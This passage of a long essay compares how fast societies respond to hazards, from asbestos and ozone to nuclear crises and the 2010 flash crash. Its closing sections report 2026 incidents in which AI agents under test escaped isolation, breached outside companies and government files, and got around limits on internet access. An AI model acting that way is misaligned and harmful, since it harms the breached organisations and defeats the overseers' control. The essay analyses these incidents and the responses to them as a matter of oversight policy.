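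The date of the warning is open to dispute. *Asbestos and disease* (2024), a review in a Scandinavian medical journal, places the early published warnings in the 1930s, which would shorten the British delay by more than thirty years. Deane's earlier report was accurate, but she was not a doctor and had no statistics. Whether her report counts as a warning depends on how much evidence a government should need before it acts.

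### Which cases get into the books

The asbestos history comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which has influenced many people's view of how societies respond to danger. Its 14 case studies cover hazards from radiation to hormones in beef. The agency asked contributors to date the first credible warning of each hazard and describe what the authorities did about it. It found many cases in which people had ignored "loud and late" warnings as well as early ones.

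All 14 cases concern things that governments at first considered harmless but that turned out to be dangerous. The editors also wanted cases of the opposite mistake, a costly precaution against a harmless product, and asked industry representatives to suggest some, but found none they considered suitable. A danger that a factory inspector noticed and removed within a year would probably not have been included either, so the collection can't show how quickly societies respond on average.

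The agency's introduction describes a quick response from the nineteenth century. Cholera broke out in central London on 31 August 1854. The physician John Snow found that nearly all of the first 83 people to die had drunk from one pump in Broad Street, and on 7 September he recommended disabling it. The authorities removed the handle the next day, although most experts rejected his theory that water spread the disease. If the table included this case, it would show a Victorian response time of eight days. But the outbreak was already declining, and London had another cholera epidemic in 1866, so removing the handle was only a small part of the remedy. Snow also had an advantage over Lucy Deane, because cholera makes people ill within hours or days.

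The agency published a second collection in 2013. According to Envirotech Online's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), the agency concluded that companies now spread new technologies around the world too quickly for society to understand the risks and respond in time. This is almost the opposite of Crawford's conclusion. PreventionWeb notes that five of the newer stories show the benefits of a quick response, so the second collection is a little less one-sided than the first. Still, neither the agency nor Crawford drew a random sample of hazards, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

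### The ozone layer, from 1974 to now

Crawford's best example of quick detection is the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chemists first made CFCs in 1928. The gases don't catch fire and aren't poisonous, so they seemed ideal for refrigerators and later for spray cans. In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock used a sensitive detector he had invented to show that CFCs were accumulating in the air, even far out over the Atlantic.

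The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina asked where the gases would end up. In June 1974, they published their answer, which was that CFCs drift upward until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), passes it to a free oxygen atom (O), and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, which is why a gas present in small amounts could do so much damage.

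Nobody had yet observed ozone loss, but some governments acted on the theory. The United States and Sweden banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The European Community relied on a voluntary agreement from 1979, according to the timeline in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. These measures largely did not cover refrigerators, foam and solvents. Figures from ACER, a Canadian environmental organisation, show that CFCs kept accumulating in the atmosphere in the 1980s.

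Twenty countries signed a convention in Vienna in March 1985 that committed them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but not to cut production of CFCs. Two months later, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Scientists had not predicted this hole because their theory left out chemical reactions on ice clouds. In September 1987, before scientists had fully confirmed that CFCs caused the hole, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later agreements replaced the cut with a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996.

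Accounts of these 13 years differ sharply. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, call them an "immediate global response" to the warning, while Brooks (2012), in *Sherwood Rowland*, argues that good science was not enough and that it took a disaster to spur action. Each account is partly right, because the bans on spray cans were based on theory alone, but binding limits for the whole industry came after the ozone hole was discovered.

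Luck also played a part, because the damage developed slowly enough for scientists to understand it in time. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement". In his Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen explained that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If manufacturers had happened to base their products on bromine, he said, the world might have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

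The remedy has worked so far. Worldwide consumption of the controlled substances fell by 99% between 1986 and 2020, the European Environment Agency reports. But CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The Antarctic hole of 2025 was among the smallest since the early 1990s. The one serious violation came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen after 2012. They traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then dropped again, but the case shows that a worldwide ban still depends on monitoring the atmosphere long after it is signed.

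### What made the ozone response fast

Writers usually give three reasons for the success. Only a couple of dozen companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont supplied about a quarter of the total. Spray cans could use other gases at once, and chemists found substitutes for most other uses within a few years. Anyone with the right instrument could measure the loss of ozone, and many voters in the countries that had to act were worried about skin cancer.

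Leaded petrol is a good test of these reasons, because it had some of the same advantages and still took about 70 years to remove. In the United States, a single company, Ethyl, sold nearly all the lead additive for decades. Engineers knew of other ways to stop engines knocking, including alcohol. The danger was also known. People had recognised lead poisoning since Roman times, and in 1924 several workers who handled the additive became delirious and died. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes an official hearing in 1925 at which many experts warned against the additive.

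Little of the early research on leaded petrol was independent of the industry. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, asks why it took two years to put lead into petrol and some sixty to deal with it. Kehoe, the lead industry's designated spokesman, led most of the research on its effects and argued that lead in the body was natural. Patterson, a geochemist with no stake in petrol, found in the 1960s that people carried far more lead than their ancestors. In contrast, scientists at universities and a government survey discovered the threat to ozone, so no company could control the evidence for as long.

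Even then, health was only one motive for removing lead. New American cars had to have catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins the platinum in them, as the Oxford Lead Symposium explains. The government also ordered refiners to reduce lead on health grounds, and industry fought the order in court and lost. In this case, a new technology gave people another reason to remove an older hazard, which supports Crawford's belief that progress helps people respond. But this was partly an accident, and societies can't count on it happening with the next hazard.

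Having few producers makes a hazard easier to control only if somebody outside the industry can measure the harm, and a substitute helps only if companies have a reason to use it. Most new hazards won't have all the advantages of CFCs, which only a few companies made. Asbestos, for example, had thousands of users, and billions of people emit carbon dioxide.

### Influenza in 1918 and covid in 2020

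Epidemics allow a closer comparison, because the same kind of threat returns and doctors can date both the outbreak and the remedy.

| | Influenza, from 1918 | Covid, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated deaths | 17 to 100 million, often put at 50 million | about 15 million by the end of 2021 |
| Share of world population | 1 to 6% | 0.2% |
| Identification of the virus | 1933, after 15 years | January 2020, within two weeks of the first public report |
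| First vaccine in general use | 1945, after 27 years | December 2020, after about a year |

Scientists were much better at identifying the cause of covid than doctors had been with the 1918 flu. In 1918, many doctors blamed a bacterium they often found in patients' lungs, and some made vaccines against it that couldn't stop the virus. Chinese scientists published the complete genetic sequence of the covid virus 11 days after Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases, so companies could begin designing vaccines without a sample of the virus.

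Death tolls are much weaker evidence of adaptation. The 1918 influenza virus killed huge numbers of people between 20 and 40, while covid mostly killed the old, who were relatively few in 1918. Many influenza victims were soldiers in crowded camps or civilians short of food. Most victims probably died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors can now often cure with antibiotics. Modern medicine would save many such patients if the 1918 virus returned, but covid's death toll was also lower because the virus was milder.

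Covid-19 vaccines saved lives, but estimates of how many differ widely. One team calculated that they prevented almost 20 million deaths in the first year of vaccination, while a later study put the figure at about 2.5 million over nearly four years. Distribution was also much slower than invention. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

The comparison looks less like a steady trend when the influenza pandemic of 1957 is included. In April of that year, the American microbiologist Maurice Hilleman read about the outbreak in Hong Kong in a newspaper, obtained samples and warned manufacturers. They had limited supplies of a vaccine ready by August, about four months after he saw the report. Covid vaccines took longer, 63 years later. Manufacturers in 1957 already knew how to make influenza vaccines and only had to change the strain. In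 the influenza pandemic of 2009, they needed about five or six months. There is still no vaccine for HIV, which scientists identified in 1983, two years after the first reports of AIDS.

So the time it takes to develop a vaccine depends on how much scientists already know about that type of virus, as well as on the year. Covid vaccines came quickly partly because researchers had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003, and others had worked on the new vaccine technology for decades. This progress favours Crawford's argument, but such preparation works best against threats that resemble earlier ones.

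### Falling deaths from storms and floods

Weather disasters are common enough that researchers can study thousands of them instead of choosing a few striking cases. In *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, Formetta and Feyen (2019) used the insurer Munich Re's records of 16,412 floods, storms, heatwaves, cold spells and droughts between 1980 and 2016. For each event, they drew a circle around the centre, estimated the population and economic output inside it, and divided the reported losses by these figures. The trend in these ratios was similar for all the radii they tried, from 50 to 400 kilometres.

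Between the 1980s and 2007–2016, the share of exposed people who died fell by a factor of about 6.5, and the share of output lost fell by a factor of nearly five. Both fell fastest in the early years and then levelled off. Poorer countries improved more than richer ones, but their death rate was still 4.4 times as high at the end. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* cites a separate World Meteorological Organization finding that deaths from weather and climate disasters fell almost threefold between 1970 and 2019.

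Better reporting may explain some of the 6.5-fold fall. Formetta and Feyen used the median event in each year, and the number of reported events grew by about 17 a year. If insurers recorded only the ten worst floods in 1985, but the ten worst and twenty minor ones in 2015, the median flood would look less deadly even if nobody were safer. But Formetta and Feyen's database contains no deaths from drought, so it leaves out famines such as Ethiopia's in the 1980s. Including them might have made the improvement look greater.

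With those reservations, this is some of the best evidence that societies adapt. People who are richer and have better forecasts and stronger houses die less often in storms. But Hill, Gorgulu and colleagues (2025), in *One-fifth of the world's population at high risk from climate-related hazards*, still count about one person in five as highly vulnerable to such events. Storms are also an old hazard. A coastal town can learn from the last cyclone because the next one will be much the same, but societies have no such experience with a new chemical or weapon.

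### Disturbance in past populations

Archaeologists have asked whether practice also helped over much longer periods. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared 16 regions over 30,000 years. They used the number of radiocarbon-dated finds from each period as a rough guide to population, and identified 154 downturns, half of them longer than about a century. For each downturn, they took the level at the start (b), the lowest level (x) and the level at the end (e), and calculated:

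resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

If a population falls from 100 to 60 and recovers to 90, its resistance is 0.43 and its resilience 0.6. Resistance would be 1 if the population did not fall, and resilience would be 1 if it recovered completely.

Both measures were higher where downturns were more frequent. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups, and Riris and colleagues suggest that repeated trouble taught people how to cope, for instance by strengthening the networks through which they shared knowledge. This would be encouraging if technological shocks become frequent, but the study's definition of frequency weakens the result. A downturn's frequency is its place in the region's sequence of downturns divided by its length. The tenth downturn therefore has a frequency of 200 per thousand years if it lasts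 50 years but only 20 if it lasts 500, although nine downturns came before it in both cases. Shorter downturns count as more frequent and also give a population less time to shrink, so part of the link between frequency and resistance may come from the definition.

The cause of 65 of the 154 downturns is unclear, and the study included only regions where earlier researchers had already found a downturn. It also compares populations that lasted long enough to leave a record of several downturns. Populations that disappeared after their first shock could hardly have had a high frequency of downturns.

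Other evidence suggests that repeated strain can wear a society down. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) examines eight centuries of building activity in what is now the south-western United States and reports that societies lost resilience before four of five major transformations. The two results can both be true if people learn from shocks they have time to recover from, but become fragile when the next shock comes too soon or their institutions stop working. An industry that changes completely every few years might be fragile in this way.

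### The world wars

Societies have learned to respond faster to hazards and to reduce deaths from storms, but they also fought the two world wars, the greatest man-made disasters of the twentieth century. The First World War killed some 15 to 20 million people, and the Second killed between 60 and 80 million, or about 3% of everyone alive. Nobody measuring progress in 1913 by falling death rates or faster communications would have predicted either war.

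Industrial technology made killing on this scale possible. Railways carried millions of men to the front and kept them supplied, and artillery caused most of the battlefield deaths in the First World War. The British navy cut Germany off from the Chilean minerals it needed for explosives. Germany might have run out of ammunition early in the war if the chemist Fritz Haber and the engineer Carl Bosch hadn't recently found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Fertiliser made by the same process now helps to feed roughly half of humanity, which makes it a good example of von Neumann's point that people can't easily separate useful technologies from dangerous ones.

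But technology alone doesn't explain the wars. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China was fought with few modern weapons, yet it probably killed at least 20 million people, mostly through famine and disease. Many victims of the Second World War also starved or were shot with ordinary rifles. Governments decided to fight, and industry let them continue for years after a pre-industrial economy would have collapsed.

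Governments agreed to ban the use of poison gas in 1925, ten years after armies began using it on a large scale. The ban largely held on European battlefields in the Second World War, partly because each side feared retaliation. The League of Nations was supposed to prevent another world war but failed within twenty years.

The absence of another world war since 1945 is encouraging, but it could be due to chance, because large wars are rare and irregular. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined almost two centuries of wars between states and calculated in 2018 that the postwar peace would have to last at least another hundred years to become a statistically significant trend. Historians may have other good reasons to think that large wars have become less likely, such as closer trade or the fear of nuclear weapons.

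### Nuclear crises and arms control

Nuclear arsenals are a state risk in Bostrom's sense. They leave little room for learning from mistakes because a full nuclear war might last only hours, whereas Britain was able to ban asbestos after a century of deaths.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, much depended on things the leaders didn't know. On the most dangerous day, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and by some accounts its exhausted captain wanted to use the torpedo until Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. The story rests on a few recollections that don't fully agree, so it isn't certain how close the captain came to firing.

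The leaders' messages also moved slowly. One long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly 12 hours to be received and translated into English. The two governments agreed on a direct teleprinter link in June 1963, and it began working at the end of August, ten months after the crisis. This response was far faster than the response to asbestos, but it required only some cables and the agreement of two governments, and no one had to sacrifice anything.

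Better communication didn't prevent a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames. Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. But US-Soviet relations were terrible that month, after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard.

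Treaties to limit nuclear weapons took longer than the hotline but achieved more. The United States and the Soviet Union first capped some of their missiles in 1972, banned a class of them in 1987 and agreed on deep cuts in 1991. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 at the beginning of 2025. Both governments gave up weapons they had spent fortunes to build, which makes this a notable case of adaptation.

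Several of the agreements have since lapsed. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the 1987 treaty in 2019. The last was New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in more than half a century, while China was quickly building up its own.

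Ozone protection and nuclear arms control had similar successes in 1987, but the success on ozone has lasted better. A company that has replaced CFCs has little reason to go back to them, because its factories now make something else, whereas a government that has dismantled warheads may want them again as soon as it distrusts its rival. Some remedies last only if each generation of politicians renews them, so the time a society takes to respond to a hazard doesn't measure how long its remedy will last.

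### Eighty quiet years

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. It is natural to conclude that the danger must be small, but a simple calculation shows how little this record proves. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one is:

0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45

Eighty quiet years are therefore almost as likely as a coin landing heads. The table gives the result for other risks.

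| Chance of war each year | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 80 quiet years | 92% | 67% | 45% | 20% | 2% |

The record is evidence against a yearly risk of war as high as 5%, but it hardly helps to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. Over the next century, though, a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about a 10% chance of war, and a yearly risk of 1% to about 63%.

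If there were 2,000 copies of the earth in 1945, half with a 0.1% yearly risk of nuclear war and half with a 1% risk, about 923 of the safer worlds and 448 of the more dangerous ones would get through the next 80 years without one. All 1,371 of these worlds would have the same reassuring record, but about a third of them would be the more dangerous kind.

Gee and Greenberg describe a small example of the same mistake. In the 1980s, workers at British asbestos plants pointed to colleagues who had spent 20 or 30 years in the factory and still came to the annual pensioners' party. The guests showed that some people survive asbestos, but measuring the risk required counting the former workers who were absent. Lucy Deane had warned about this in 1898.

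If a danger killed everyone, no one would be left to observe it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that people will therefore tend to underestimate such dangers. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has disputed this, arguing that survival is still ordinary evidence of safety. The disagreement matters less for nuclear war, which would probably leave some people alive to record it. The calculation with 2,000 earths works on either view because it treats survival as evidence, though not very strong evidence.

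We can sometimes learn more about the risk of nuclear war from near misses than from the fact that no war has happened. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban crisis would lead to war at "between one in three and even". If the lower figure was right, those 13 days carried as much risk as 40 years at 1% a year. Many historians think he exaggerated, since both leaders were looking for a way out, but he didn't know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes.

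## Automated trading and AI systems that act faster than people respond

Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to judge a false alarm, which was enough time to reason about it, but some automated systems leave people no time to think. Stock markets have used such systems for decades, and exchanges keep exact records of every trade, so regulators could reconstruct one of the worst failures almost second by second.

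### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. That autumn, the staffs of the SEC, which regulates shares, and the CFTC, which regulates futures, published a joint report on the event. Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints most of the report's summary. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole market, or to protect themselves against a fall, without trading 500 different shares.

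Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m., the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price of the E-mini falls by about 3% |
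| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The price falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops trading in the E-mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to rise |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |
| 3:08 | The E-mini has nearly regained its earlier price |

The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a similar order, partly by hand. This time the program finished in about 20 minutes because its only rule was to target 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

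Heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers, which is why the fund's rule sounds sensible. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell many times a second and seldom hold much for long. They soon began selling the contracts to each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Under the fund's rule, that volume would justify selling up to about 2,400 more contracts, although hardly anyone new wanted to buy. The fund's program also ignored the price.

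The end of the fall was too fast for anyone to watch. CME Group, which owns the exchange, reported in a letter published by the SEC that the E-mini dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The last six points took five thousandths of a second and came from orders people had set earlier to sell automatically if the price fell far enough.

A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many dealers' systems had stopped automatically, as designed, so that staff could check whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been some disaster they hadn't heard about. Many dealers withdrew from the market. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at placeholder offers to buy for a cent, which dealers had posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. Over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, took place at least 60%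 away from the price at 2:40, some at a cent and others at $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel these trades.

The stock market overall ended the day down about 3%. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their earlier price. The crash was therefore a serious but brief failure of steadiness, and it never threatened the market's survival.

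### A crash in which the fastest traders behaved normally

The fast traders' software does not appear to have gone wrong during the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, made by more than 15,000 accounts. Among the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, they classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. The second-by-second relationship between changes in these traders' holdings and changes in the price was the same during the crash as on the three days before.

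The fast traders kept to their usual limits and together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few when the fund was trying to sell 75,000. Just before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. The slower dealers kept their contracts until after the pause, and their trading, unlike the fast traders', differed from the previous days. The market crashed even though its busiest traders were doing what they did every day, so testing each of their programs separately on 5 May would probably have turned up nothing to fix.

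Researchers still disagree about the causes. Kirilenko and colleagues mention one study that attributes the crash to a breakdown in the usual link between the prices of futures and shares, and another that found unusual trading hours before the crash. The exchange's software stopped the fall 13 minutes after the fund began selling, but American authorities took almost five years to charge a possible culprit whom the official report had missed. In April 2015, they accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of placing huge orders that he meant to cancel, to mislead other traders. They said he had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders, though economists doubt that his orders had much effect.

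### Circuit breakers

CME Group (2010) credited the five-second pause with ending the crash by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own software, and we can't know what would have happened without the pause. But prices stabilised as soon as trading resumed, which supports the claim. The pause applied only to the futures, though, and many individual shares kept falling.

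Stock exchanges already had circuit breakers, rules that halt trading across the whole market, but the fall wasn't large enough to trigger them. The exchanges have since added more.

| Response to the flash crash | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary official report | 18 May 2010 | 12 days |
| Pauses for single shares, at first only those in the S&P 500 | June 2010 | about a month |
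| Price bands for the largest shares | April 2013 | almost three years |
| Permanent approval of the price bands | April 2019 | almost nine years |

Schapiro and Gensler (2010), in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, noted how quickly the preliminary report had appeared. The first new rule, which also came quickly, stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved sharply within five minutes. But the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that these pauses began only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could trigger one.

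The price bands prevent extreme trades. Exchanges calculate a share's average price over the last five minutes and allow trades only within a set percentage of it. With a band of 5%, a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If its price doesn't move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. Regulators also lowered the threshold for stopping the whole market from a 10% fall in a day to 7%. On 6 May 2010, prices were down more than 8% at their lowest point, so the new rule would have closed the market for 15 minutes.

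The price bands had to be revised after 24 August 2015, when prices fell steeply at the start of trading. Trading in some shares halted, resumed and halted again because they had reopened at inaccurate prices. The exchanges introduced a better reopening procedure in November 2017. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) cites the exchanges' finding that they cancelled fewer trades under the bands. SEC economists also found that the bands reduced brief, extreme price swings more than the earlier single-share pauses had, though this result depended on the method they used.

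Officials spend years arguing about what price move should trigger a circuit breaker, and a computer then halts trading within a fraction of a second of that move. This allows a quick response to failures even in a very fast system, provided people know in advance what to measure. They knew that a share price falling by half in a minute is a bad sign, but it is harder to choose a threshold for a kind of failure nobody has seen before.

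On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital began sending millions of unintended orders. The failure didn't show up clearly enough in prices. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its staff couldn't find the fault and had no procedure for quickly shutting the system off. Its computers had sent employees 97 e-mails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody had acted on them.

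### Cheaper trading on ordinary days

Automated trading also has benefits that are easy to miss because they come as small savings on many quiet days. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, studied a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange replaced the price quotes dealers entered by hand with automatic ones, a few stocks at a time, which gave trading programs faster information. Because the change was gradual, the economists could separate the technology's effect from that of other events, as in the study of telephone operators.

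They found that the gap between the buying and selling prices narrowed, especially for large companies. If the gap on a share shrinks from ten cents to six, someone who buys 100 shares and later sells them saves $4. An investor who trades once a year would hardly notice, but a pension fund that trades millions of shares would.

Faster trading technology has made markets steadier on most days and probably less steady on a few. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concludes that automation has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some kinds may make periods of stress worse. Both effects can arise because fast traders avoid holding much, which helps them offer good prices but leaves them unable to absorb a very large sale.

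### AI agents in the markets

The trading programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. Financial firms are now starting to use more flexible AI agents, and regulators have changed their minds about whether existing regulations are adequate. Phoebe Seers (2026) reported that the Bank of England had insisted for years that they were. In April 2025, one of its committees described several ways in which AI might endanger the financial system. A year later, after members of parliament accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen, it said it was running simulations and studying how AI agents might affect trading, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

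In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in *Agents of change* (2026), telling other central bankers that it was unrealistic to expect a person to check every action an agent takes. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her warning that agents might all respond to the same trigger in similar ways and make a crisis worse. Mori and Johnson saw something like this when their agents crowded into the same bar. The Bank is considering circuit breakers or "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI systems threatened it.

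Breeden was warning about the future and didn't claim that AI agents had already caused a crash. A kill switch would also have drawbacks. On 6 May 2010, each dealer who switched off made the market worse for the others. If AI agents came to do most of the buying, stopping all of them at once could remove most of the buyers along with the fault. Pausing all trading for a few minutes avoids that problem, because nobody has to sell during the pause.

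### How fast AI systems are improving

Rules for AI may also go out of date sooner than rules for trading programs did. A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, mostly on software tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the same work. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later.

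METR calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. At the faster rate it grows about 17-fold in a year, and at the slower rate not quite fourfold. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months, which means eightfold growth in a year.

These figures are uncertain. In March, METR corrected an assumption, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. By May, the best systems were close to the limit of what its tasks could measure, and METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. A system that fails half the time is also of limited use for work that nobody checks. METR's tasks have clear goals and easily scored results, unlike much real work. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI systems could improve quickly at narrow skills, such as making AI research more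 efficient, without improving as much at the broader tasks that matter to the economy.

The time horizon also doesn't measure how fast a system works. An AI agent may finish in ten minutes a task that takes a person five hours, or run many copies of itself, and those abilities matter more than its time horizon to anyone trying to stop it.

Other measures also show fast progress, though it isn't always speeding up. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between GPT-2's release in 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. If the same holds for newer systems, an ability that only a few companies can afford today may be within reach of many more people in a few years, and regulators could then no longer rely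 on watching a few companies.

### How long people took to notice

Several incidents in 2026 show how long people take to discover what AI agents have done. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

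| Incident | Start | Discovery or disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI traces it to its agents on 20 July | 9 days |
| An OpenAI agent opens non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | 18 June | The Australian government learns of it on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's Claude models breach three organisations during badly configured tests | April | Anthropic discloses it on 30 July | 3 to 4 months |

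Nine days is very quick compared with asbestos or leaded petrol, but by then the attack had been over for a week. The victim had also announced the attack before the company running the agents knew they were responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. At ten seconds per message, a person would need almost five working weeks to read them all.

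Oversight at this scale therefore needs software that reads the messages, or a simple alarm like those on stock exchanges. Agents meant to be isolated shouldn't exchange any messages, so an alarm could have gone off at the first one. But OpenAI would have had to anticipate that particular failure, which was much harder before July than it looks in hindsight.

The delays in the table measure different things. A company may know about an incident long before it tells anyone, so the 84 days in the Medicare case may include both slow detection and slow reporting. Like the list of bans on old poisons, the table leaves out cases that nobody has discovered yet.

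### Company pauses and public rules

The companies acted within weeks. On 18 August, 29 days after tracing the attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites in the summer. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably kept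 to what it was allowed to do in tests.

These pauses slowed OpenAI down in a fierce competition, so they weren't empty gestures. But the response time should be counted until a remedy works, and a new breach came just over three weeks after the largest training run restarted. It's too early to tell whether the September measures will work better. OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

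Governments moved more slowly, and the European Union delayed some of its rules. Under its AI Act, companies that make or use AI for "high-risk" purposes, such as screening job applicants, were to face new duties from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law came into force that postponed most of the duties to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow 16-fold during the 16-month postponement, or between five and six times at the slower rate measured since 2019.

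However, the postponement is a weak example of failure to respond to the July attack, because lawmakers had been working on it long before and the high-risk duties mainly concern unfair or unsafe uses of AI, not agents that escape from a test. Separate duties for the makers of the most capable general models have applied since August 2025. The same amending law also addresses a more familiar harm fairly quickly. From December 2026, it bans AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who haven't consented.

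President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September, 71 days after OpenAI traced the attack. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no court can enforce it. On 25 September, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China. The Cuban missile crisis similarly led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which took ten months to start working. Nobody yet knows how long the new channel will take.

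The companies responded fastest, but they were also judging the safety of their own products, as the asbestos and lead industries once did. Governments can bind every company at once, but they need time to consult the people affected, and in 2026 they acted quickly only when they asked companies for promises.

### The argument over slowing down

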